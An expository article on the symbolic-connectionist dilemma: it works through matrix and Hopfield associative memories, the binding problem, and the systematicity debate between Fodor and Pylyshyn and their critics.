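# The Symbolic-Connectionist Dilemma: Why Distributed Neural Memories Lack Explicit Declarative Structure

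## Symbolic and neural memory, and what "declarative" means

The symbolic-connectionist dilemma is a problem in cognitive science and artificial intelligence about two ways a memory can hold facts. A symbolic memory consists of discrete records, each a string of symbols at its own address, like the rows of a database. A neural memory holds facts in the connection weights or activation patterns of a network of simple units. Connectionism is the older name for the research programme that studies minds through such networks. With a symbolic memory, a program can look up a fact, list all the facts and delete one of them, but it cannot easily find the record that best fits a garbled or partial description. A neural memory does that readily and shares storage between facts, but nobody can point to the place where a particular fact is stored.

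People seem able both to recall things by association and to state and reason about what they recall. The smell of floor polish can remind someone of a school corridor, and they can then say which school it was, correct the year and draw conclusions. *An Entropic Associative Memory* (Pineda, Fuentes and Morales, 2020) describes natural memories as "associative, declarative and distributed". Associative means that a cue resembling the content, or forming part of it, is enough to retrieve it. Symbolic computer memories are declarative but neither associative nor distributed. Neural memories are associative and distributed, but they are not declarative because they are "unable to express symbolic structure" and nobody can explicitly store or retrieve information in them.

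The journal version, *An entropic associative memory* (2021), lists five properties instead of three. It adds that natural recall constructs something new each time, while a computer copies a record out, and that people immediately reject a cue for something they never learned. Both versions propose a memory made of tables as a remedy, and both treat the charge against neural networks as settled. For that charge, the 2021 text relies on a 1988 critique by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. This charge is the contested part of the dilemma, since hardly anyone disputes that symbolic records do not by themselves recall by resemblance.

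### Lookup by address and recall by cue

A computer's main memory is a long row of numbered places. To read a fact, a program supplies the number of a place and gets back an exact copy of whatever was last written there. The number is unrelated to the content, so place 417 may hold the capital of Peru today and a phone number tomorrow. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted this with how people search their memories. Given the clues "actor, intelligent, politician", many people quickly come up with a name, often even if one of the clues is wrong. Hash coding, which computes a record's address from part of its content, can partly reproduce this ability, but only if the clues contain no errors and the programmer knows beforehand which combinations of clues will come up. Otherwise the machine has to search the store for the best fit, which is possible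 in principle but takes a lot of computation and is awkward to program.

A neural network consists of units and the connections between them, and it has no addresses. Each unit has an activation, a number for how active it currently is, and each connection has a weight. To get its own activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. If a weight is negative, the sending unit inhibits the receiving one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Activations are temporary, but the weights persist, and the network learns by changing them.

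Hinton and colleagues concluded that a pattern that is not currently active does not exist anywhere in the network. The weights can re-create it when a cue arrives, but each weight contributes to many patterns. This sharing defines a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many items. In a local representation, every item has its own unit. Pineda (2020), in *Entropy, Computing and Rationality*, credits Hinton with summarizing the contrast as one-to-one for local and many-to-many for distributed. By that test, an ordinary computer's memory is local, because two words never overlap in the same cells.

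### A memory in one matrix

The smallest neural memory with both properties is a single matrix of weights. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the design to the correlation matrix memory that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. Each fact is a pair of vectors (lists of numbers), a cue and an answer. To store answer x under cue a, one adds their outer product x aᵀ to the matrix. The entry in row i and column j of this product is the i-th number of x times the j-th number of a. Adding every pair to the same weights is called superposition. To recall an answer, one multiplies the matrix by its cue.

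Take two answers, x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), and two cues, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). The outer product x aᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The outer product y bᵀ has rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum is the memory:

M = x aᵀ + y bᵀ, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

Multiplying M by cue a gives (1, 0.6). The right answer was (1, 0), so the memory has returned it together with 0.6 of the other answer. The algebra shows where the extra comes from:

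M a = x (a·a) + y (b·a) = 1·x + 0.6·y.

The number 0.6 is the dot product, or overlap, of the two cues. Cue b likewise returns (0.6, 1), its own answer plus 0.6 of x. If the cues were at right angles, the overlap would be zero and both answers would be exact. Unlike lookup by a numbered address, the memory also tolerates damage to the cue. The damaged cue (0.9, 0.1) returns (0.9, 0.62), which is still nearer to x than to y.

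The stray 0.6 is interference if the two facts are unrelated, but it can be useful if they are related. Hinton and colleagues describe someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and then thinks it more likely that gorillas do too. If the patterns for the two apes overlap, a network generalizes this way automatically, through the same arithmetic that produced the error above. Cues at right angles would prevent both the interference and the generalization.

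Designers of current language models face the same trade-off. Some of these models use linear attention, a variant of the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text that needs less computation. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) describes its memory as a matrix of this kind, to which every stretch of text adds the outer product of a "value" (the answer) and a "key" (the cue). According to *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026), other stored values then interfere in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the query. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) calls this interference the central failure that newer variants are designed to fix.

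One repair is to check what the memory already predicts for a cue and write only the correction. In the example above, after the first pair alone, M has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and cue b returns (0.6, 0). The correct answer is (0, 1), so the rule stores the difference, (−0.6, 1), under b, and the rows of M become (0.64, −0.48) and (0.6, 0.8). Cue b now returns exactly (0, 1), but cue a, which correctly returned (1, 0) before the second fact was added, now returns (0.64, 0.6). Going over both pairs repeatedly would eventually make both answers right, because a and b point in different directions, but this requires keeping the old facts available to present again.

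Long random vectors interfere less, because most of their overlaps are small and partly cancel. For n pairs in a matrix with d rows and d columns, *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* puts the size of the interference at about √n/d, against a signal of 1. For 100 pairs in a 100-by-100 matrix, the interference is about 0.1, and a later step that picks the best-matching answer from a list can usually remove it. Real cues, however, are not random. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) splits the error of a purely additive memory into a part that shrinks as the memory grows and a part that comes from the geometry of the cues and persists even with more capacity.

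### Why the list of facts is not in the matrix

Interference makes recall inexact, but even a memory with perfect recall can lose the record of which vectors were stored. Suppose a memory stores each vector as its own cue by adding the vector's outer product with itself to a matrix. Storing (1, 0) and (0, 1) adds a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) to one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), and their sum is the identity matrix. If an empty memory instead stores (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the first outer product has 0.5 in all four places and the second has 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. Their sum is also the identity matrix.

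Two different lists of facts have produced the same memory, M. It recalls every fact on both lists without error, but inspecting it cannot reveal which list was stored. Testing candidates does not help either, because M is the identity matrix and returns every cue unchanged, including cues that nobody stored. More generally, if the columns of a matrix X are the answers and the columns of a matrix A are the corresponding cues, the memory is M = X Aᵀ. For any invertible matrix R, the answers XR and the cues A(R⁻¹)ᵀ give the same M, so infinitely many lists could have produced any memory that holds two or more pairs.

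A reader of M who knows that only (1, 0) and (0, 1) can occur as cues and answers can resolve the ambiguity and recover the list from the matrix. But that knowledge is a dictionary kept outside the memory, which matters for the whole dilemma. Deleting a fact also requires outside information. Subtracting x aᵀ from M removes the first fact cleanly, but this needs x and a, which together are a separate record of that fact.

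Given a blend of two cues, a linear matrix memory returns a blend of two answers, whereas the network of the physicist John Hopfield tends to return just one, because its units have on-off thresholds. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, connected these units to one another and set the weights by counting. For every stored pattern, the weight between two units goes up if they agree in that pattern and down if they differ. To recall a pattern, one sets the units to a partial or faulty version of it and lets them update one at a time, each switching on or off according to its weighted input. With symmetric weights, every switch lowers a quantity that Hopfield called the energy, so the network settles into a stable state, usually the stored pattern nearest the start. His example was a physics reference that the fragment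 "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve in full. The network can store only about 0.15 patterns per unit before errors become severe. With 100 units, 5 patterns were nearly always stable, but when 15 were stored, about half came back nearly intact and the others drifted to quite different states. Adding patterns well beyond the limit makes all of them irretrievable.

Letting the network settle does not recover the list of stored patterns, because it can also settle into patterns that were never stored. The mirror image of each stored pattern, with on and off exchanged, is also stable. When Hopfield started networks of 30 units with 5 stored patterns from random states, about 10% of the runs ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2017) state in their survey, *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories*, that a pattern's stability does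 not show that it was stored.

### The binding problem

Superposition can also lose structure inside a single fact. Suppose a network has a vector for each word and represents a sentence by adding them up. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the sentence "cats chase dogs". Its representation is

e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs),

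where e(cats) is the vector for "cats", and so on. Addition ignores order, so "dogs chase cats" has exactly the same sum. Here a dictionary of word vectors is no help. With it one can recover which words were in the sentence, but who chases whom is gone. Subtraction (4 − 7 against 7 − 4) and "if P, then Q" raise the same difficulty.

The binding problem is how a network can join an element, called the filler ("cats"), to its position, called the role (the one who chases). A network could represent "cats as chaser" and "cats as chased" with two unrelated vectors. This would preserve the order of the sentence, but it would require a separate vector for every combination of word and position, which McCoy and colleagues think is an unlikely scheme for language models. It would also lose the fact that both vectors concern cats. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues recognized that a whole cannot be represented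 by simply adding its parts, and suggested combining each part with its role before adding. Much of the later work on structured vectors develops that suggestion.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with a red apple beside a green pear. A network that registers only "red, green, apple, pear" cannot tell that scene from a green apple beside a red pear. An older name for this loss is the superposition catastrophe. According to *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), it once led people to believe that connectionist representations could not capture hierarchical structure.

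That belief was too strong, though the errors are real. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) reproduces a case in which a model, asked about one cell of a picture puzzle, merged the contents of two neighbouring cells and reported a triangle with an X inside. The paper measures binding information in image networks as the number of bits by which a network's internal representation reduces uncertainty about which objects, meaning which combinations of features, are in the scene. In Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep one vector per patch plus one summary vector for the whole, the summary vector held less than half of this information. The patch vectors together held almost all of it, and a fairly simple trained decoder could read it out. Whether a network "has" the binding therefore depends on which vectors are examined and what decoder is available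 to read them.

### What "declarative" asks for

Pineda, Fuentes and Morales use the word "declarative" to make at least two complaints about neural memories. The first is that they cannot express symbolic structure, which concerns the internal structure of a single fact. The second is that nobody can store or recover information in them explicitly, which concerns both keeping facts apart and being able to use them. It is clearer to treat "declarative" as three requirements, which a memory may meet or fail separately.

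A representation has constituent structure if it consists of parts that have content themselves and processes respond to those parts. In an address on an envelope, for example, the sorting office reads the town and the postman reads the street and number. Replacing the town gives a new address that everybody can interpret. A red traffic light has no constituent structure, because the light means "stop" but no piece of it means anything. The sum for "cats chase dogs" also lacks this structure, because it has no part for the role of each animal. Researchers dispute whether a part must be physically present or whether it is enough that some operation can recover it.

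A memory has separability if one can list its stored facts, and can add, change or remove one without disturbing the others. The owner of a paper address book, for example, can read through all the entries, or replace a friend's old number without changing any other. The matrix M has little separability. Adding the second fact altered what came back for the first, and it was impossible to tell from the identity matrix which facts it held.

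Many people can type a door code that they cannot recite. To tell someone the digits, they have to mime the movements. The code lacks general access, which is the ability to retrieve a stored fact from any relevant cue and use it in any process, including verbal report. Somebody who knows that the spare key is under the flowerpot can recall this when asked about the key or the flowerpot, or when planning how to get in. The matrix offers a small formal parallel. Multiplying M by cue a gives roughly x. Going from answer to cue takes the transposed matrix, and Mᵀx is (1, 0), which is exactly a. The link from x back to a is in the weights, but a network that only runs forwards cannot use it.

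Evidence that a neural memory meets one of these requirements is not evidence that it meets another. A codebook in which 17 stands for "cats chase dogs" and 18 for "dogs chase cats" has perfect separability but no constituent structure. A single vector that binds each word to its role may preserve the structure of one sentence, but other sentences stored in the same units may interfere with it.

Psychologists use "declarative" in a related but narrower sense. *Memory and Brain Systems* (Squire, 2009) describes declarative memory as conscious memory for facts and events, and nondeclarative memory as the skills, habits and dispositions that show only in performance. A child knocked down by a large dog may keep both a memory of the event and a lasting fear of dogs that feels like a personality trait. The distinction comes from studies of patients such as H.M., who became profoundly forgetful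 after an operation on the medial temporal lobes. Some severely amnesic patients could still learn a task slowly by trial and error, but they could not describe it afterwards, and their performance collapsed when the experimenters changed the task's format.

That collapse is a failure of general access, the requirement on which the two uses of "declarative" are closest. In *declarative memory*, an entry in a thesaurus of memory psychology, Arnould defines the term as "know that" information that people can verbalise, access consciously and easily modify. Verbalising is part of general access, and easy modification is close to separability. The definition doesn't include constituent structure, a requirement that comes from logic and computing. It does include consciousness, which is not part of any of the three requirements, so a database can meet all three without anyone thinking it is conscious.

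Human memory is also a lenient standard. *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* describes declarative memory as flexible and able to guide behaviour in new situations, but also slow to access and fallible, and Hinton and colleagues point out that people often cannot tell a true memory from a plausible reconstruction. Yet human memory runs on neurons, and Squire locates its lasting store in connections between widely spread regions of the cortex. This makes it hard to argue that no neural network could have declarative memory in the psychologists' sense. It remains open whether the brain does this by implementing something like separate symbolic records.

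## The classical position: thinking requires symbol structures

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argue that human thought shows patterns that make sense if the mind works on structured symbols but would be a coincidence if the mind were a network. They use "Classical" for theories of the first kind, which are modeled on the computers of Turing and von Neumann. Pineda, Fuentes and Morales base their case against neural memories on this critique, but it is almost entirely about constituent structure and hardly addresses separability or who can report a stored fact.

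Classicists and connectionists both hold that mental states represent the world. Both can accept that people follow rules that are not explicitly represented in their heads, because a Classical machine can have its whole program wired in, and only the data it works on must be explicit. They also agree that a network of simple threshold units can carry out the operations of a Turing machine, apart from the limits of finite hardware. They disagree about whether the states that represent the world, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call the cognitive level, relate to one another as nodes in a network do or as expressions in a language do. The fact that neurons form a network does not settle this, because the circuits of an ordinary computer also pass excitation among threshold elements while the machine runs a symbolic program.

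### Two conditions

A system is Classical if it meets two conditions. The first is that its representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some representations are atomic, and others have parts that are themselves representations. The content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its parts and how they fit together. Fodor calls such a system in the mind the language of thought.

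The second condition is that processes respond to this structure. For example, an operation might find any expression of the form P&Q ("P and Q") and write down P. It turns "A&B" into "A" and the much longer "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)" into "(A or B or C)", because only the form matters. The operation doesn't use the meanings of the letters, yet it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. Logicians have found many such operations, and Classicists hope that something similar holds for everyday reasoning. If so, a purely physical device could have thoughts that follow sensibly from one another.

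Fodor and Pylyshyn mean both conditions literally. A Classical brain needs a physical state for each atomic symbol and a physical relation that joins symbols into expressions. The relation that joins A to B in "A&B" must be the same as the one that joins "A&B" to C in "(A&B)&C", or do the same job. The joined symbols need not be near each other, since a computer may scatter the symbols of one expression across its memory. But the relation must help cause what the system does next. A machine that contained symbolic expressions but ran on some other principle would fail the second condition. Their example of such a principle is energy minimization, as in Hopfield's network.

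### The tape and the nodes

To show what a network lacks, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two very small machines that both infer A from A&B.

The first machine has a tape on which it writes expressions such as "A", "B", "A&B" and "C&D". Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The second machine is a network of labelled nodes. Node 1 is labelled "A&B" and node 2 is labelled "A", and they are connected so that exciting node 1 excites node 2.

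Both machines infer A from A&B. On the tape, the expression "A&B" contains an "A" as a physical part, and the machine infers A by detaching that part. In the network, node 1 activates node 2 but does not contain it. The tape machine can also infer C from "C&D" without any additions, whereas the network needs more nodes and another connection.

The diagram of the network hides this difference because the label "A&B" contains an "A". But the label belongs only to the diagram. If somebody relabeled node 1 "rain" and node 2 "Tuesday", activation would flow as before, whereas changing the symbols on the first machine's tape changes what that machine does. Labels can matter to whoever builds a network, though they play no part once it is running. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention a theorem-proving network by Ballard, for which a mechanical procedure works out the wiring from a set of labels.

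Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a representation has constituents only if its parts themselves have content. This is their reply to a connectionist who might object that real networks represent each idea with a pattern over hundreds of units, which has many parts, rather than with a single node. Suppose node 1 is really a pattern over 500 units, none of which stands for anything alone. The pattern is spread out in space but still atomic as a representation, much as the word "cup" has three letters, none of which names a piece of a cup.

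In many networks the units do stand for small properties, which connectionists call microfeatures. The pattern for CUP, for example, includes a unit for "has a handle". Here too Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that the pattern has constituents in the relevant sense. Having a handle is part of what "cup" means, just as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. But the word "bachelor" does not contain the phrase "unmarried man" in the way that the sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "Mary".

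Their most detailed objection is to an idea they find in Hinton and colleagues, that a network could represent a sentence by a set of features which each combine an element with its role. "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This separates it from "Mary loves John", but trouble returns with two facts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" becomes

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient},

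and so does "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". This is the red apple and the green pear over again, one level up. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would help, but then the network needs about as many primitive features as there are sentences. Even these would not separate "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". The remaining way out is to let "John-agent" have real parts, John and agent, which combine by general rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn regard that as conceding the Classical point. In 1988 they knew of no worked-out proposal for doing it within a connectionist architecture.

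### Productivity

Three of the four arguments for the Classical view start from a regularity in what people can think. The other, the argument from productivity, is the oldest and starts from a claim about what people could think without limits of time and memory. According to this argument, a person's knowledge of a language covers an unlimited number of sentences, and a finite brain can manage this only if it builds representations out of parts, using rules it can apply repeatedly.

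The premise that people can understand unboundedly many sentences is an idealization, since nobody ever understands more than a finite number. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend it by pointing out that people do better with hard sentences when they have more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper. These aids seem to relieve a shortage of working memory without changing the person's knowledge of the language. A Turing machine allows the same distinction, since one can add tape without changing the program. In a network, the connections are both the program and the only lasting memory, so adding units changes the connections and therefore the computation. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that a network cannot have an expandable memory and so cannot be productive. This conclusion holds for a network that keeps everything in its own units and connections. Coupling the network to a separate store that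 can grow avoids it, but does so by adding the distinction between memory and program that Fodor and Pylyshyn called for.

Rumelhart and McClelland, who led the connectionist revival of the 1980s, rejected the premise that linguistic competence is unlimited. They pointed out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people have no trouble with other nested sentences, such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", even when they are extended further. One would expect difficulty with one kind of nesting if an unlimited competence had to run on limited resources. Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn did not want their case to depend on an idealization that the other side rejected, so they declared the productivity argument moot.

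### Systematicity

Their replacement argument does not assume an infinite capacity for language. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers are never in this position. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Vocabulary is different, because someone can easily know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

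Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so thoughts must come in the same clusters as sentences. The obvious explanation for the clustering is that the thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John consist of the same parts in different places, so anyone who can think one can think the other. If each thought were a separate node, there would be no more reason for the two to go together than for "rabbit" to go with "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind made up of unrelated abilities "punctate", and they say that no such minds exist.

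Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim that thought is systematic to animals without language. They think it would be odd to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. They grant that this is an empirical question, but they would bet that such animals are not common.

They cite hardly any experiments for the claim that thought is systematic, and some critics have called the claim a myth. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, finds its empirical basis in the linguistics of the 1960s. Noam Chomsky had stressed that most sentences people hear are new to them, and that people understand these sentences at once. Children hear a limited sample of sentences and extrapolate from it to a very large number of others.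 Aizawa also makes the claim more exact by defining two abilities as "intrinsically connected" if a person would not have either without the other. Not every pair of thoughts is connected in this way. Someone with no concept of Mary may be able to think that John loves John but not that John loves Mary.

Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that language is also only partly systematic. On Aizawa's reading, this does little harm to their argument. Their rivals' theory is compatible with there being no systematicity at all, so even a moderate amount needs explaining.

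### Compositionality and inference

Even if the two sentences about John and the girl share their parts, it does not follow that understanding one helps with the other unless "loves" means roughly the same in both. The third argument, from compositionality, adds the premise that a word must make about the same contribution to every expression in which it occurs. Idioms are exceptions, so knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". The premise also explains why anything that is a brown cow is brown, and why the same pattern holds for red squares and many other things.

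The connectionist Paul Smolensky denied that representations keep a constant content in this way. He expected that a network would get one pattern for "coffee" from comparing a can with coffee to a can without, and a very different one from comparing a tree with coffee to a tree without. The patterns would share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the inference that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This is valid because "slower than" is the same relation each time. If the relations are merely similar, someone must explain what kind of similarity keeps the inference valid. Transitivity is not enough (a relation is transitive if, whenever A bears it to B and B bears it to C, A bears it to C). "Furrier than" is also transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris,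 it does not follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

The fourth argument, about inferential coherence, starts from the premise that people who can draw one inference can generally draw others of the same logical form, at least if the others are not much more complex. For example, someone who can infer "John went to the store" from a sentence about two people and from one about four can also infer it from one about three. The tape machine could not easily have a gap at three, because it handles every conjunction with a single operation. A network has separate nodes for P&Q and P&Q&R, and each needs its own connection to P, so one could build a network that simplifies premises with one, three or five parts but not with two, four or six, or only premises it acquired on a particular day.

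Fodor and Pylyshyn say that the last three arguments are "really much the same". In each, they note that related capacities occur together and infer that the underlying representations share parts. The compositionality argument applies this inference to meaning, and the coherence argument applies it to reasoning, so both would be much weaker if related thoughts did not occur together. The productivity argument would still stand, but only for those who accept the idealization. This is why so much of the later debate is about systematicity alone.

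### Failure or implementation

A connectionist can wire a network so that it has a node for "b loves a" whenever it has one for "a loves b". Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipate this and reply that a policy of building systematic networks does not explain why all naturally occurring minds are systematic. They argue that some mechanism must make them so, and the only one they know of is a system of structured symbols.

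McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the resulting choice as a dilemma. Connectionism is not an adequate theory of how the mind is organized if it cannot explain systematicity, and it is not an alternative to the language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one. Fodor and Pylyshyn have no objection to the second outcome, but they think it would disappoint many connectionists. A theory of how neurons implement symbols would relate to psychology roughly as molecular physics relates to geology, and molecular physics does not replace geological theories about rocks and rivers.

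Fodor and Pylyshyn consider two other options for connectionists. One is to accept structured representations but hold that association is the only process that operates on them, which was roughly David Hume's view of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that association does not respond to structure, so it could not make use of it. The other option is to claim that networks explain only some mental processes, such as estimating how often things occur together.

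The choice is awkward for anyone who wants networks to replace symbols in psychology, but much less so for someone who wants to build a memory that recalls by resemblance and also holds structured facts. A network that implemented a symbol system and kept its associative recall would achieve that. Even within psychology, calling a network an "implementation" has not settled the debate. Phillips (2007), reviewing Aizawa's book *The Systematicity Arguments*, describes how people first denied that thought is systematic, then argued over whether networks can be, then over whether systematic networks are mere implementations, and finally over whether an implementation is as uninteresting as Fodor and Pylyshyn claim.

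### Recall by content and tolerance of damage

Neural memories are attractive because they can recall from a partial cue and resist damage. Fodor and Pylyshyn include both properties in their list of reasons people give for preferring networks. Their general reply is that such reasons confuse the symbol system with the hardware that runs it.

Losing some brain tissue rarely deletes one particular fact, whereas a fault at one address of a computer memory can. But a symbol system can also use registers that spread their contents over physical space. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest optical or chemical storage, or even registers built from connectionist networks. They add that spreading a representation over the units of a mathematical model protects it only if those units also sit in different places in the brain. This reply seems right. How well a memory survives injury depends on where its contents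 are physically stored, so it is weak evidence about whether those contents have parts.

Connectionists argued that people recall by content, recognizing a face or a word among tens of thousands of alternatives faster than any serial search could. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that the Classical view doesn't require a serial search. Many symbolic processes can run at once, and computers with large numbers of parallel processors already existed.

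This answers the point about speed, but associative recall also needs a measure of resemblance. In a matrix memory, that measure is the overlap between patterns, which also extends facts about chimpanzees to gorillas. Because this affects content, it is hard to dismiss as a matter of hardware. Fodor and Pylyshyn say in a footnote that almost any theory of the mind implies some distance between representations, and that the interesting evidence would show that a theory implies the right one. That demand is fair, and it applies to symbol systems as well. A Classical memory can have associative recall, but someone has to add the measure of resemblance, just as someone has to add structure to a network.

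### Exhibiting systematicity and explaining it

After 1988, researchers proposed a number of networks as answers to the challenge. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, included models by Pollack, Smolensky, Chalmers and others among these, and found it generally unclear whether the models met the challenge. Fodor and McLaughlin, for instance, argued that Smolensky's did not. The disagreement was partly over what the challenge demanded, exhibiting systematicity or explaining it, a distinction Aizawa (1997) draws in the title of *Exhibiting versus Explaining Systematicity*.

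Researchers can test whether a network behaves systematically by training it on some sentences and testing it on their variants. To explain systematicity, however, a theory has to show why minds of the kind it describes must be systematic. Phillips's review illustrates the difference with an invented case in which every network with an even number of nodes is systematic and no network with an odd number is. The theory that minds are networks would then be compatible with systematic minds, but it would not explain why all minds are systematic. Adding the assumption that all minds have an even number of nodes would make the theory fit, but only because someone had chosen the assumption for that purpose.

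Aizawa then applied the same standard to the Classical theory. As Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines a Turing machine with the vocabulary John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the three reversals. The machine builds its sentences from meaningful parts, and the sentences' meanings depend on those parts in a regular way. Yet it can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John, so a compositional code does not entail systematicity.

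The example may look like a cheat, because in it John never occurs as the one loved. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, give a tighter one. They describe a grammar in which both John and Mary can occur in both roles, and which still cannot produce "Mary loves John". One way to write such a grammar is with two rules:

- "John loves N"
- "N loves Mary"

where N is either name. The rules produce "John loves John", "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Mary", and that is all. The single rule "N loves N" would produce all four sentences. Both grammars are Classical, so a Classicist who wants to explain systematicity has to say why minds have the second sort and never the first.

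Assuming that they do would be ad hoc, meaning that the assumption's only support is that it makes the theory fit. Aizawa takes his example from astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this by tying the circles of those two planets to the Sun, but his theory would have worked as well with the circles untied. In Copernicus's system the two planets orbit inside the Earth's orbit, so they can never appear opposite the Sun, and no further assumption is needed. Fodor and Pylyshyn in effect accuse connectionists of relying on an ad hoc assumption like Ptolemy's to explain systematicity, and Aizawa argues that the classical explanation relies on one too.

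Recursive rules, which can apply to their own output, do not guarantee that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John." A grammar that can put "it is not the case that" in front of any sentence guarantees only that whoever can think a thought can also think its negation.

### What a Classicist can answer

Phillips (2014), in *Analogy, Cognitive Architecture and Universal Construction*, quotes a Classical reply that the language-of-thought theory posits a grammar that generates all and only the thoughts a person can have, so having the right grammar is part of the theory rather than a separate assumption. Phillips objects that nothing in the theory guarantees that this grammar is systematic. The objection seems sound, because if a person could think only three of the four thoughts about John and Mary, a grammar that generated only those three would be the right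 one for that person.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation of systematicity makes the extra assumption that a single category fills both the subject and object positions. They suppose that English has sentences of the form noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. A mind with separate categories for lovers and the loved could have "John" in both and "the girl" only in the second, so it could think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. As some evidence for the single category, Fodor and Pylyshyn cite Steven Pinker's finding that children never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. That finding is itself an instance of systematicity in speech, so it supports the assumption but doesn't explain why minds satisfy it.

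Phillips and Wilson try to solve this problem with category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. They propose that the mind forms the product of a set of agents and a set of patients, which contains every possible pair, together with two maps that return the first and second member of a pair. A product cannot omit a pair, so the grammar with the gap does not qualify. This guarantees systematicity wherever the mind forms products, but it does not explain why the mind should form products rather than something less complete. Phillips argues in a later paper that products make the best use of shared components. That would explain why systematic minds are efficient, but not why all minds must be systematic.

 

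A better Classical reply gives up the claim of necessity and compares the two theories. It starts from two facts that Aizawa distinguishes. Some abilities to think particular thoughts occur together, and the thoughts in question are about the same things. Neither fact implies the other. For example, a mind could be able to think that John loves Mary if and only if it could think that the cat is on the mat.

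Suppose each thought has its own unstructured symbol, say a heart for "John loves Mary" and a club for "Mary loves John". Losing the heart would not affect the club, and the symbols would not explain why both thoughts are about the same two people. If the thoughts are instead made of parts, someone who loses the concept of John, or of loving, loses both thoughts. The shared parts explain both why the two abilities go together and why the thoughts are about the same people. Fodor and McLaughlin observed that, in a network with a separate node for each thought, wiring "a loves b" to come with "b loves a" is no more natural than wiring it to come with some unrelated thought.

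This reply holds even for the grammar that leaves out "Mary loves John", because the thoughts that grammar does produce still depend on one another through the parts they share. Classical theory therefore explains why related abilities cluster, though it does not guarantee that every cluster is complete. Since systematicity is patchy in real languages, that may be all we should expect from a theory of the mind.

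Phillips's review also raises the possibility that the standard itself is wrong. Aizawa concedes that philosophers cannot say in general what makes an assumption ad hoc and can only argue from historical cases such as planetary motion, which may be a poor guide to psychology. Under a more relaxed standard, both sides could count as explaining systematicity once they added suitable assumptions, and they would be compared by how much each had to add. Networks whose nodes have no internal structure would have to add a great deal. The difference would be much smaller for a network whose patterns have parts that its processes can use, and the 1988 argument does not show that such a network would have to implement a Classical machine.

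## The distributed position: knowledge without separately stored facts

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what thoughts must be made of, whereas connectionists began by asking how people can answer questions about things they never specifically learned. The best-known answer came in 1986 from the parallel distributed processing programme, led by David Rumelhart and James McClelland. On their account, a memory can produce an answer when the question comes, using connections formed while learning about similar things, so it does not need a record of every fact.

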